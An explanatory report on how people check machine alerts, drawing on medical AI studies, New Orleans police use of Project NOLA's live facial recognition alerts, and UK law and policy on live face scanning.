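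Judging first took no extra time, but it seems to have made the radiologists reluctant to change their minds. After seeing the software's answers, they revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. The software was more accurate than either group, so they probably missed some correct diagnoses by keeping their first judgments.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and others made their own diagnosis before consulting it. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% using ordinary reference sources, then 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps,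 physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9% better.

This trial is good evidence against a rule that people should always judge first. But the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so following it usually helped. The physician's diagnosis also appeared to influence the AI's opinion when the AI went second, despite instructions to assess the case independently. That may have reduced the difference between the two orders. Judging first seems most valuable when the approver's job is to catch a machine's mistakes, and less valuable when the machine diagnoses more accurately than the approver.

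People don't always trust machines too much. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied radiologists who gave a second opinion on breast scans from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from another radiologist. An approver who is suspicious of machines may therefore be a better check on a machine's alert than on a colleague's request.

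However, suspicion helps only if people can tell which advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. More informative displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that people are checking well.

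### Ignoring an alert needs a defence

When a detective decides not to run a search, nobody records the decision, and if the suspect's picture was in the database, nobody may ever find out. An alert can leave a record even when an officer ignores it, and if the person it flagged later commits a crime, the officer appears to have ignored a warning. An officer who acts on an alert and stops the wrong person can cite the alert as justification. Officers therefore have a reason to act on alerts whether or not the alerts are correct.

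The best evidence on how others judge such decisions comes from medicine. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy and judged whether the physician had acted reasonably. The scenario varied in whether the hospital's AI recommended the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and in whether the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation.

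All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation for the standard dose than to reject it. When the recommendation was for a nonstandard dose, they thought accepting and rejecting it were about equally reasonable. This might seem to reflect a preference for standard care, since a physician who rejected the standard dose went against both the AI and normal practice.

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose better isolates the AI's influence. On a seven-point scale, American adults rated a physician who gave the standard dose at 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the physician had overruled the AI to give it. For the nonstandard dose, the corresponding ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Physicians who agreed with the AI were therefore rated about 0.4 points higher, whichever dose they gave. German adults and German physicians also tended to rate agreement with the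 AI higher, but in each group the difference was significant for only one of the two doses.

These are opinions about a fictional case in which the patient always came to harm. They suggest that disagreeing with a machine can be harder to defend afterwards, but don't show that physicians give in to the pressure to agree. Some physicians do have reason to feel that pressure. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on their images, and over half of the respondents in a survey of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

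Actual behaviour is more mixed. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes British radiologists who began using AI to prioritize chest X-rays. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could also see the patient's history and earlier images.

Concern about how they look to others can even make people rely less on a machine. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), online participants classified images over 50 rounds with AI recommendations. Those in a group designed to heighten concern about their image relied on the AI less and performed worse, although their pay depended only on accuracy. Which choice is harder to defend probably depends on the workplace. Following the machine may be embarrassing where colleagues admire independent judgment,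 but in a police force that investigates every missed alert, dismissing one is the greater risk.

### People who have to ask often don't

But query-driven systems help only when somebody makes a request. Kunar asked 20 students with no medical training to search mammograms, a tenth of which showed a cancer. In one version of the experiment, the students could choose to see the software's markings after looking for themselves. They did so in only 34% of trials, even though the markings would often have helped them. Likewise, a detective may never search for a suspect whom a street camera would have found.

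Busy professionals also fail to ask for help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback on a visit, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt the assistant to run in the background and alert clinicians to possible errors.

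The researchers, from Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the automatic version. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. An assistant that clinicians consult in 60% of visits cannot catch errors in the other 40%, but the study did not compare the automatic version with the button, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the need to ask.

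People may not ask for help because they don't recognize that they need it or are reluctant to admit it. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) investigated this reluctance with 20 people who built a puzzle with a robot and could call on a human for assistance. An unrequested warning could most help people who are confidently wrong, because they have no reason to ask.

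People can also arrange in advance for help to arrive automatically. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 participants solved puzzles by sliding blocks to free a toy car. In one mode, they pressed a button for help. In the other, they gave the AI a small standing authorization by setting how long they could sit idle before it took over and how many moves it could then make. They could also press a button to stop it once it had begun. Performance was similar in both modes, but participants viewed the AI more favourably when help arrived automatically. However, the AI always made the best possible moves, so participants had no mistakes to catch.

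Unrequested advice might even be easier to reject in some settings. People who have worked on a request may feel invested in the answer, but they have put no effort into a suggestion that appears by itself. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis, based on writers who used an assistant that made unrequested suggestions. It is plausible for a sentence in an essay, but seems less likely to hold for a police alert, which a supervisor may later ask the officer to explain.

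### Designs that keep people checking

The most direct remedy is to let people look for themselves and then always show them the machine's answer. In Kunar's second experiment, participants searched each mammogram before the software's markings appeared. They missed fewer cancers than when the markings appeared immediately, and raised no more false alarms. This approach preserves some independent judgment, and people see the machine's answer without having to ask for it. But they may search less carefully if they expect the machine to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who knew they would see the software's output afterward looked at less of the image than readers without software.

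This design is difficult to apply to a street camera, because nobody can examine 100,000 faces before the software does. A police force could still ask an officer to compare the two pictures and form a view before seeing the software's confidence score. The officer would know that the software had flagged the pair, so the judgment would not be fully independent.

A similarity score may be more useful than a verdict alone. Mueller and colleagues showed participants 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed two different people. The software classified every pair correctly. One group of 54 saw its similarity scores, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", and so more likely to miss a mismatch. They were also overconfident about the pairs on which the software was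 least certain. Participants knew the software was extremely accurate, but none matched its perfect performance.

Showing alternatives can also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. On questions the AI had answered correctly, seeing its two best answers raised people's accuracy from 44% without help to 61%. On questions it had answered wrongly, their accuracy did not change significantly. A person shown two answers still has to choose between them, whereas a person shown a single alert can just say yes or no. Warning people that the AI can be wrong may have a similar effect. *The message matters* cites evidence that people search images more thoroughly when they believe the software is less accurate.

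Designers can also interrupt people less often. At Penda, clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert, which appeared as a pop-up, but could choose whether to open a yellow one, which appeared as a bell. In early tests, gaps in patients' histories triggered too many red alerts, so Penda made the threshold more lenient because clinicians might start to ignore them. This protects clinicians' attention for the most serious cases, but it also means that the people who set the threshold decide which possible errors clinicians are allowed to overlook.

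Finally, an organization can show people rare targets more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find such targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was short bursts in which targets appeared often and people learned whether they had been right. A police force could adapt this by mixing pairs of faces that it knows to be different into its officers' alerts, which would also show how many false matches they catch. But the bursts also caused more false alarms in the experiment. Officers who became better at spotting the software's mistakes might also dismiss more of its correct alerts, and each test would take time away from checking real ones.

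## What happened in New Orleans when automatic alerts replaced requests?

In New Orleans, a supervisor had to approve each face search before the police ran it. From early 2023 to April 2025, officers also received automatic alerts from cameras the city did not own, and no supervisor had to approve these alerts. The city had written its rules for requested searches, and people there still disagree about whether the rules covered the alerts.

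### From a ban to a request form

The city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens revealed that detectives had access to it. The detectives had been sending pictures to state and federal agencies, which ran the searches. According to The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use*, the city justified its earlier denials by saying it did not own the software. The argument about what counts as "use" began with these requests, before anyone was sending alerts.

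The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* quoted the ban's main provisions. City officials could not obtain, access or use the technology or "information derived from" it. An exception, which seemed minor in 2020, let the city use facial recognition evidence that others produced, as long as they did not produce it "with the knowledge of, or at the request of" any official.

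In February 2022, during a surge in violent crime, Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the council to reverse most of the ban. Her proposal would let police send requests to outside agencies that owned the software, according to The Lens' *Mayor Cantrell moves to reverse bans on facial recognition* (2022). That July the council voted 4–2 to allow facial recognition. The ordinance listed 39 crimes that police could use it to investigate, Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

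Some council members proposed a second ordinance requiring officers to get approval for each request from a judge or magistrate commissioner, and to swear that all other ways of identifying the person had failed. The criminal court's judges objected that nobody had shown them how the technology worked or how police would use it, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*. The council dropped the requirement and in August passed the rest, including a duty on the police to report their requests every quarter. That left approval to police supervisors, the kind of internal check that critics of the FBI's searches consider too weak.

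The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), which took effect in October, requires a detective with a picture of an unknown suspect to fill in Form 357 as a sworn statement. The detective must give the reason for the search, name the crime, and, unless the matter is urgent, certify that other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed. The detective's supervisor approves or denies that one request, and the department's Intelligence Unit checks it again.

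If they approve it, a trained examiner compares the software's candidates with the picture by eye. Other examiners then peer-review any likely match, and a supervisor gives final approval. The detective receives a report with a warning that the match alone does not justify an arrest, and has 30 days to report whether the match helped. The department must also record who requested the search, who approved it, the suspect's age, gender and race, and whether there was a match or an arrest.

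The policy forbids officers from using facial recognition "as a surveillance tool". It also bars them from searching body-camera footage for people with open warrants, and from using the software to confirm the identity of someone they have already identified. These rules suit a system that puts a name to an unknown face, which is nearly the opposite of searching a crowd for people whose names the police already know.

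Even the policy's definition of facial recognition is written for requests, describing a process that displays the closest matches to a picture "uploaded to an image database". A defender of alerts could argue that street-camera alerts fall outside this definition, and therefore outside both the approval rule and the surveillance ban, because no officer uploads anything. An opponent could reply that the camera uploads an image whenever it captures a face. The people who wrote the definition probably had neither argument in mind.

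### Few requests and fewer matches

Officers made little use of the procedure. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) counted 15 requests in nine months. The requests produced possible identities in five cases, but the match was bad in two of them. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* quotes a federal audit that found 19 requests in 2023 and only one match that helped investigators. The two counts probably overlap.

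Form 357 may have deterred some requests, as approval rules seem to have done at the FBI. But investigators told the auditors they were put off by earlier answers, which had come back slowly and seldom identified anyone. Much of the delay probably came from sending pictures to a state intelligence centre, where several people had to agree on a match. Removing the supervisor's approval might not have made the system much more attractive. The audit report did not mention Project NOLA, which began sending officers alerts that same year and was much faster.

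### Project NOLA's alerts

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, it collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property, and the camera hosts pay an annual fee. Lagarde added live facial recognition in 2022, and about 200 of the cameras now have it.

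The software compared passing faces with Project NOLA's own list. When it found a match, an app on officers' phones showed them the person's name and location. Officers then investigated the person and tried to make an arrest there. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* points out that nobody had to supervise or independently verify the alert. An officer could therefore act on a match without a written reason, a supervisor's approval or peer review.

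Accounts of the list differ. The Register's *Show us your face* (2025) describes a database of more than 30,000 people, which Project NOLA compiled partly from police mugshots, while Michigan Public reported in December 2025 that Project NOLA had about 250 people on its "hot lists". The smaller figure may count only the people the network was actively searching for. In July 2025 Lagarde told WDSU television reporter Schirm (2025) that the network scanned only for people with felony warrants. By December he had told Michigan Public that he tracked some people on his own initiative because they appeared to be involved in serious crime. One list was for people he linked to gang activity whom the cameras had recently recorded with a gun. Lagarde has also said that police could not add or remove names. If so, no public official controlled the list.

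Schirm tested the system by walking through the French Quarter with Lagarde, who had added himself to the list. The cameras flagged Lagarde 74 times in 90 minutes. The test shows that the network can follow a listed person through a busy district, but it doesn't show how often the network mistakes someone else for that person. Because one person can trigger so many alerts, the "hundreds of hits" Lagarde reports on busy days could come from a fairly small number of people.

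Biometric Update attributes at least 34 arrests to the alerts, while Schirm reports at least 43 in the first half of 2025 alone. The second figure is surprisingly high, since alerts to the city's police stopped in April. It may include arrests by the state and federal agencies that Project NOLA also helps. Neither source reports how many alerts were wrong or how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. The arrests are also hard to compare with the 19 formal requests, because detectives filed requests to identify suspects, while the alerts located people already on a list.

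The police could not easily supply the missing figures because, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, they kept no records of the alerts. The arrests also did not appear in the quarterly reports to the council. According to The Register, several police reports did not mention facial recognition, so defendants may have had no chance to challenge it. The Lens' *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (2025), an opinion article by the security engineer Matthew Wollenweber, includes a screenshot of an alert that Project NOLA sent to a detective in June 2024. The department had told Wollenweber that it had no records of using facial recognition.

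### The pause and the withdrawn ordinance

The Washington Post began asking the city for records in February 2025. In April, after a police captain raised concerns, police chief Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts until she could be sure they were legal. The following month, The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) made the arrangement public. Kirkpatrick said she had been unaware of the alerts, according to Biometric Update, but Lagarde told Fox News that Kirkpatrick had earlier assured him they complied with department policy.

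A police official, David Barnes, then drafted an ordinance that would have let police use live facial recognition to find wanted people, suspects in serious crimes and missing people. It would have required a supervisor's approval for every use and a formal agreement with any outside provider. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the council postponed its vote several times before one of the sponsors, Oliver Thomas, withdrew the proposal. Action Network's *Stop Ordinance 35125*, a campaign page, dates the withdrawal to 21 August.

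The proposal would also have kept the duty to report facial searches to the council. The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025) noted that a quarterly report might have to account for millions of scans, because the cameras scan everyone in view. That count would mostly measure how busy the street was, so it would be more useful to count alerts, additions to the watchlist and arrests. Biometric Update's summary of the proposal does include matches, watchlists and arrests.

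The police continued to deal with Project NOLA after the pause. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an ACLU article (Stanley, 2026), describes emails that Wollenweber obtained through public records requests. They show that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. On 5 November, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account at her request. The department dismissed a complaint from Wollenweber on the ground that sending such requests was not a "use" of facial recognition.

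Stanley infers that the practice was still continuing in April 2026. That is plausible, but it is unproven because Wollenweber had received no records from after November. Lagarde told Michigan Public in December that he was still sending the police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted somebody he knew they were looking for. Kirkpatrick had paused the automatic alerts, but the police could still learn from Project NOLA where a wanted person was.

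### Was an unrequested alert a "use"?

Rafael Goyeneche, head of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, told Schirm that "technically, no law was broken". He said the ordinance let police use facial recognition "if they didn't request it or control the system". On this view, a Project NOLA alert was like a phone call from a member of the public who had recognized a wanted man.

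The ACLU and the privacy group EPIC disagree with Goyeneche. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) calls the alerts a clear violation because the 2022 ordinance allowed searches only in specific cases of violent crime. Stanley, of the ACLU, relies on the ban on using the technology as a surveillance tool. Both have a good case that the council did not intend to permit live scanning, but neither addresses the exception Goyeneche cites.

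The exception in the 2020 ordinance applied only if the city had not generated the evidence, requested it or known that someone was generating it. Goyeneche's summary makes the exception sound broader because it mentions control and requests but leaves out knowledge. If a shopkeeper ran facial recognition software at the door and one day phoned the police with the name of a robber, the exception would apply as long as the police had no part in producing the name and didn't know that anyone was trying to. Project NOLA, by contrast, sent alerts for about two years to officers who had logged into its system to receive them.

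Goyeneche could reply that officers didn't know about any particular match until it appeared on their phones. But that reading would make the condition about knowledge nearly redundant, since officials can rarely know about a match in advance unless they have asked for one. Lawyers usually avoid such readings. Logging in also looks like a request for future alerts, even if the officer doesn't know whom they will concern. The 2020 wording therefore favours the ACLU and EPIC on regular alerts, and Goyeneche on a genuinely unexpected tip.

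This conclusion depends on how much of the original wording the council kept. New Orleans City Council's *Completed Agenda* (2022) records that the council amended the city's surveillance technology rules that July. According to ASIS International, the amended law lets police use facial recognition evidence that somebody volunteered, so some form of the exception seems to have remained. If the council dropped the condition about knowledge, Goyeneche's argument would be considerably stronger, though he would still have to explain why logging in was not a request.

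A more basic problem with the department's approval rule is that it gives a supervisor no way to accept a justified alert and reject an unjustified one. If an alert is not a "use", nobody has to approve it. If it is, a supervisor must approve it in advance, which is impossible when nobody knows the match is coming. The rule can therefore only allow all alerts or forbid them all.

### The case for alerts

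Kirkpatrick paused the alerts because of doubts about the law, but she still considers live facial recognition a valuable tool. She accepts unrequested alerts but wants the city to be responsible for them by running its own system, within limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she told Michigan Public.

Supporters mainly argue that alerts save time for an understaffed police force. Schirm cites a report by the consulting firm Teneo, which found that the department was too short-staffed to respond in real time without automated help. Lagarde says that during the pause his cameras spotted a woman wanted for sex trafficking seven times before police arrested her. The network also spotted two of the ten men who escaped from a local jail in May 2025, and police soon captured both.

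These cases show that alerts can find people whom officers would otherwise miss or find later. But the cases come largely from people who want the alerts back, and nobody has published a comparable list of mistakes. The jailbreak is also weak evidence for permanent alerts. Police knew the names of the ten men, so an official could have approved a search for all of them in one decision and ended it after their capture. The escape happened during the pause, but Kirkpatrick confirmed that police still used Project NOLA's cameras in the manhunt.

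### A draft policy for locating people

The New Orleans Police Department has also drafted a replacement for the 2022 policy. The draft, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, keeps Form 357 for identifying unknown people and adds rules for finding people the police can already name.

| | 2022 policy | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of facial recognition | Finds the closest matches to an uploaded picture | Helps identify a person by their face, with no mention of an upload |
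| Main purpose | Naming an unknown person | Naming an unknown person or locating a known one |
| Who approves | The detective's supervisor, for each request | Usually a lieutenant or above, in writing |
| Use as a "surveillance tool" | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Peer review of matches | Required | Recommended |
| Removing a person's data from the system | No specific rule | Required once the investigation no longer needs it, with an exception for some outstanding warrants |

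The draft would let police use facial recognition to locate someone who is missing or wanted on an arrest warrant, to prevent a crime that would cause death or serious injury, or to investigate a crime listed in the city code. The department would have to work with the city's camera centre to ensure that anyone entered into a locating system met these conditions.

A lieutenant's approval would then be a standing authorization limited to one person. It would restore some of what Form 357 achieved, because someone would have to give a reason for looking for that person before the cameras found them, and the decision would go on file. But one approval could produce any number of alerts, and the draft sets neither an alert threshold nor a fixed expiry date for entries.

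Under the draft, officers would have to log whether a search to identify somebody produced a match, but for a search to locate somebody they would log only whether it led to an arrest or charges. The department could then count its successes without learning how often the cameras had flagged the wrong person. The draft requires officers to log every use, including information from outside organizations, but doesn't define "use", so the argument over unsolicited tips could continue. One sentence still requires approval "on a case-by-case basis by" but ends before naming who should give it.

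The department does not appear to have adopted the new policy. The document was still marked "DRAFT" in March 2026, and the council had not passed the ordinance that would have legalized live scanning. The 2022 policy, including its ban on surveillance, is probably still in force.

### What the alerts changed and what they did not

Some of these problems would have arisen even if the city had owned the cameras. Nobody can approve a match before it happens, and the person can walk away during peer review.

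Lagarde, rather than a public official, controlled the list because the network was privately owned. British police also receive live alerts, but a senior officer approves each deployment and the criteria for the list. Project NOLA had no contract with the city of New Orleans that could impose such conditions, and its footage is not subject to public records law. Lagarde considers his network more accountable than a government system because the people who host a camera can unplug it. But hosts do not choose the names on the list, and passers-by have no control over the cameras.

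Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public that the state or federal government could take over a city-run system, and that no city ordinance could prevent this. She linked this concern to the recent increase in immigration enforcement. Keeping the network private does not remove the risk entirely, since Project NOLA already runs searches for state and federal police.

The claim that the police never asked for the alerts depended on the cameras being privately owned and the alerts being sent automatically. If the city had run the cameras, it would have been generating the alerts itself, and the police could not have called the results unsolicited if Project NOLA had only answered requests.

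The emails from November 2025 show a separate problem, in which officers bypassed an approval rule that could have worked. An officer who sends Lagarde a photograph and asks him to find the suspect is making a query, and so is the officer who asked in another email for footage of a suspect wearing a particular bag before a robbery. A supervisor could have reviewed each of these requests in advance, and the 2022 policy required officers to send all facial recognition requests through the Intelligence Unit.

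Such informal dealings began well before the alerts. Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* reports that police dispatchers were taking Lagarde's calls about crimes in progress in 2015, seven years before he added facial recognition. A better rule for alerts would not by itself stop officers from emailing him, so the department would also have to check what they ask for. It could be hard to tell from Project NOLA's records which officer had run a search because, according to Wollenweber, its users shared accounts and passwords for years.

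## How does the law authorize live face scanning when nobody requests each match?

British police authorize live face scanning before the camera starts. A superintendent in London can't approve a match before it happens, just as a supervisor in New Orleans could not approve a Project NOLA match in advance. A force adopts the programme by buying the software and publishing rules for its use. A senior officer then approves the place, time and purpose of each deployment. The force also decides who goes on the watchlist and how high to set the alert threshold. All of these choices affect which passers-by the police approach.

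No act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. The technology has nonetheless spread through police forces, according to *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), a submission by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. Forces rely on their general common-law powers to prevent and detect crime, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law. Each force's own policy therefore covers much of what a statute might settle, and the force can rewrite that policy.

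### From approval to a stop on a London street

The current policy of London's Metropolitan Police, adopted in September 2024, allows live scanning in only three situations, according to the official summary of the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Officers may scan at hotspots for crime or missing people, during protective security operations such as those at major events, and where specific intelligence suggests someone they are looking for is likely to be.

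Suppose a shopping street has unusually many robberies. An officer applies to scan faces there on Friday afternoon, giving the hours, the purpose and the kinds of people who will be on the watchlist. The authorising superintendent must consider whether the likely benefit justifies scanning everyone who walks by, and whether the cameras might discourage people from joining a lawful protest. The superintendent can refuse or change the plan, perhaps by shortening the hours. In an emergency, an inspector can approve a deployment, and a superintendent reviews the decision afterwards.

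Staff compile the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the deployment, partly to avoid including people officers have just arrested. The list can run to thousands of names, and staff delete it afterwards. Crime figures and intelligence about the area are enough to justify deploying at a hotspot, even if the police don't expect any particular person on the list to turn up. The police announce the deployment in advance and put up signs near the cameras.

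The software turns each passing face into a set of measurements and compares them with the list. If there is no match, it deletes the measurements at once, and the operator sees only a blurred face. If the similarity score passes the threshold, the operator and officers nearby see the live picture and the one from the list side by side. An officer then decides whether they show the same person and whether to approach that person or do nothing.

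Shaun Thompson, a community worker, had this experience near London Bridge in February 2024. The software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. A more careful decision about the deployment would probably not have prevented this, since the mistake concerned one face and arose only when Thompson walked past. Only the officers on the street could have corrected it, and to do so they had to distinguish Thompson from a brother who looked very much like him.

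### How requested searches differ

An officer who searches stored images or checks someone's identity by phone needs less approval than an officer who wants to scan a street.

| | Live scanning | Search of stored images | Phone check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the comparison | A person walks past the camera | An officer submits a picture | An officer photographs someone |
| Whom the police are trying to identify | Anyone passing who is on the watchlist | The person in the picture | The person in front of the officer |
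| Reason for examining that person | None before the alert | A link with an incident or inquiry | A need to know who the person is |
| Who approves the use | Usually a superintendent, for the whole deployment | Depends on the force's rules, with no general need for a superintendent | Usually the officer, under the force's rules |

This makes some sense, because the superintendent's approval has to make up for the missing reason in live scanning. But a search of stored images also affects people the officer has not picked out. The software compares the suspect with millions of people in the police database, any of whom could appear in the results just for looking like the suspect.

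The threshold for these searches also had a large effect but received very little public debate. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised it the year before, after tests found that the software made more false matches for some ethnic groups. The change cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change about a month later. Officers were submitting the same kinds of pictures for the same reasons, so a rule about approving each request would not have affected the choice of threshold. The Home Office has since tested replacement software, which forces can adopt from 2027.

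Live scanning has the same problem, and some agencies now put the setting in their written rules. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes rules for immigration officers that include accuracy thresholds and watchlist safeguards.

### The Bridges case

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the first major legal challenge to live face scanning. South Wales Police had cameras running near him twice, while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. He was not on a watchlist, and nobody stopped him. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the scanning had been unlawful.

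Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". A published policy can form part of that law, but it must be clear enough to stop officers making arbitrary choices. The judges found that the South Wales policy failed on what they called the "who question" and the "where question".

The force could list wanted people and suspects, but it could also list people about whom it wanted intelligence, a category that could include almost anyone who interested the police. The policy also did not limit deployments to places where officers had reason to think that people on the list would be. Together, these gaps meant that the policy would not have stopped an officer from listing a personal enemy and placing the camera outside that person's home.

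The court also found fault with the force's data protection assessment and held that the force had not done as much as equality law required to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse.

Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The court thought the effect on him was negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people who walked past. Live scanning differs from a single search mainly in how many people it checks, so if a superintendent weighs the intrusion one person at a time, scanning 100,000 faces is almost as easy to justify as scanning a hundred. Critics of live scanning think the total intrusion is what matters, because the practice makes it difficult to cross a city without being checked.

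The ruling did not require anyone to approve each match, or anyone outside the police to approve a deployment. A force could comply by writing a tighter policy and following it.

### The 2026 ruling on the Metropolitan Police

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police still had too much freedom because the policy in practice allowed scanning across large parts of London, especially in busy areas. They also objected that officers could identify a crime hotspot partly from "operational experience", which they considered vague.

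The High Court rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. It took "operational experience" to mean the force's accumulated knowledge, which staff use together with crime data and intelligence, and called this "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of a single officer. The judges also pointed out that being busy does not make a street a hotspot, since many crowded places don't qualify and some quiet ones can. The policy had detailed rules on who could be listed and where cameras could go, so it lacked the gaps the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales.

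The court answered the complaint about large parts of London by saying that a power's lawfulness depends on whether clear rules control how officers use it, not on how broad it is. A policy could therefore permit scanning in many places and still pass this test if its criteria were clear. The test is reasonable for arbitrary decisions, which the claimants had complained of, but it doesn't limit the amount of scanning.

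Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they made no separate claim under the equality duty that had helped Bridges. The case also concerned only the September 2024 policy, which the force adopted seven months after officers stopped Thompson. So the court did not decide whether the police should scan as much as they do, or whether the stop was lawful. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was likely.

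### Faces, alerts and arrests

The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition covers about 200 deployments in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced about 2,100 alerts, ten of which the force counted as false. A Home Office paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), reports 962 arrests in the same period.

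On these figures, the software sent an alert for roughly one face in 1,500, and more than 99% of the alerts were correct. At the worst rate in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the same crowds would have set off about 500 false alerts, so the system did far better on the street. A high threshold probably explains much of the difference. But the police can confirm that an alert was false only if someone identifies the person, and the count leaves out listed people whom the cameras missed. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to establish a racial difference in the software's error rate, but they are a reason to keep checking for one.

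More than half of the alerts did not lead to an arrest, even though nearly all were correct. Some people are on a watchlist because a court has put conditions on them, and an officer who stops them may find that they are complying. According to the Home Office, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026 and arrested seven. The other 79 stops may have been justified as checks, but none would count as a false alert, because the software had identified the right people.

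Rhodes (2026) reported in November, in *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026*, that the Metropolitan Police attributed more than 3,000 arrests over two years to live face scanning. If the force counted these in the same way as the earlier 962, the annual number has roughly doubled. The Home Office also links the fixed cameras in Croydon to a 10.5% fall in crime from the year before. It gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall could have other causes. Its announcement also omits the number of faces scanned there and the number of false alerts.

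Older totals for faces scanned are less reliable. Privacy International (2026) cites reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.7 million faces in 2023, but that appears to be the 2024 total for all forces in England and Wales.

### What the government proposed in November 2026

The government consulted the public on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. The changes would go into the Police Reform Bill. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work.

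The proposals say more about when police may scan and who will check on them afterwards than about who will approve the scanning.

| Decision | Position in November 2026 | What the Home Office announced |
|---|---|---|
| Running a programme | General police powers and each force's policy | Specific powers and duties in statute |
| Place and time | A superintendent or above approves each deployment | Scanning only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area; no new approver named |
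| Watchlist | The force sets criteria, which the authorising officer should approve | Use must be proportionate; a legal code will set standards; no new approver named |
| Software and threshold | The force chooses its settings, with the help of test results | Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race; no approver named for the threshold |
| Breaches | Several regulators and the courts | One watchdog, which could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology |

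The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says that a new oversight body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards. These powers apply once a programme is running. A police force could begin scanning without the body's permission, and the body would then have to discover a breach and persuade a judge to grant an injunction.

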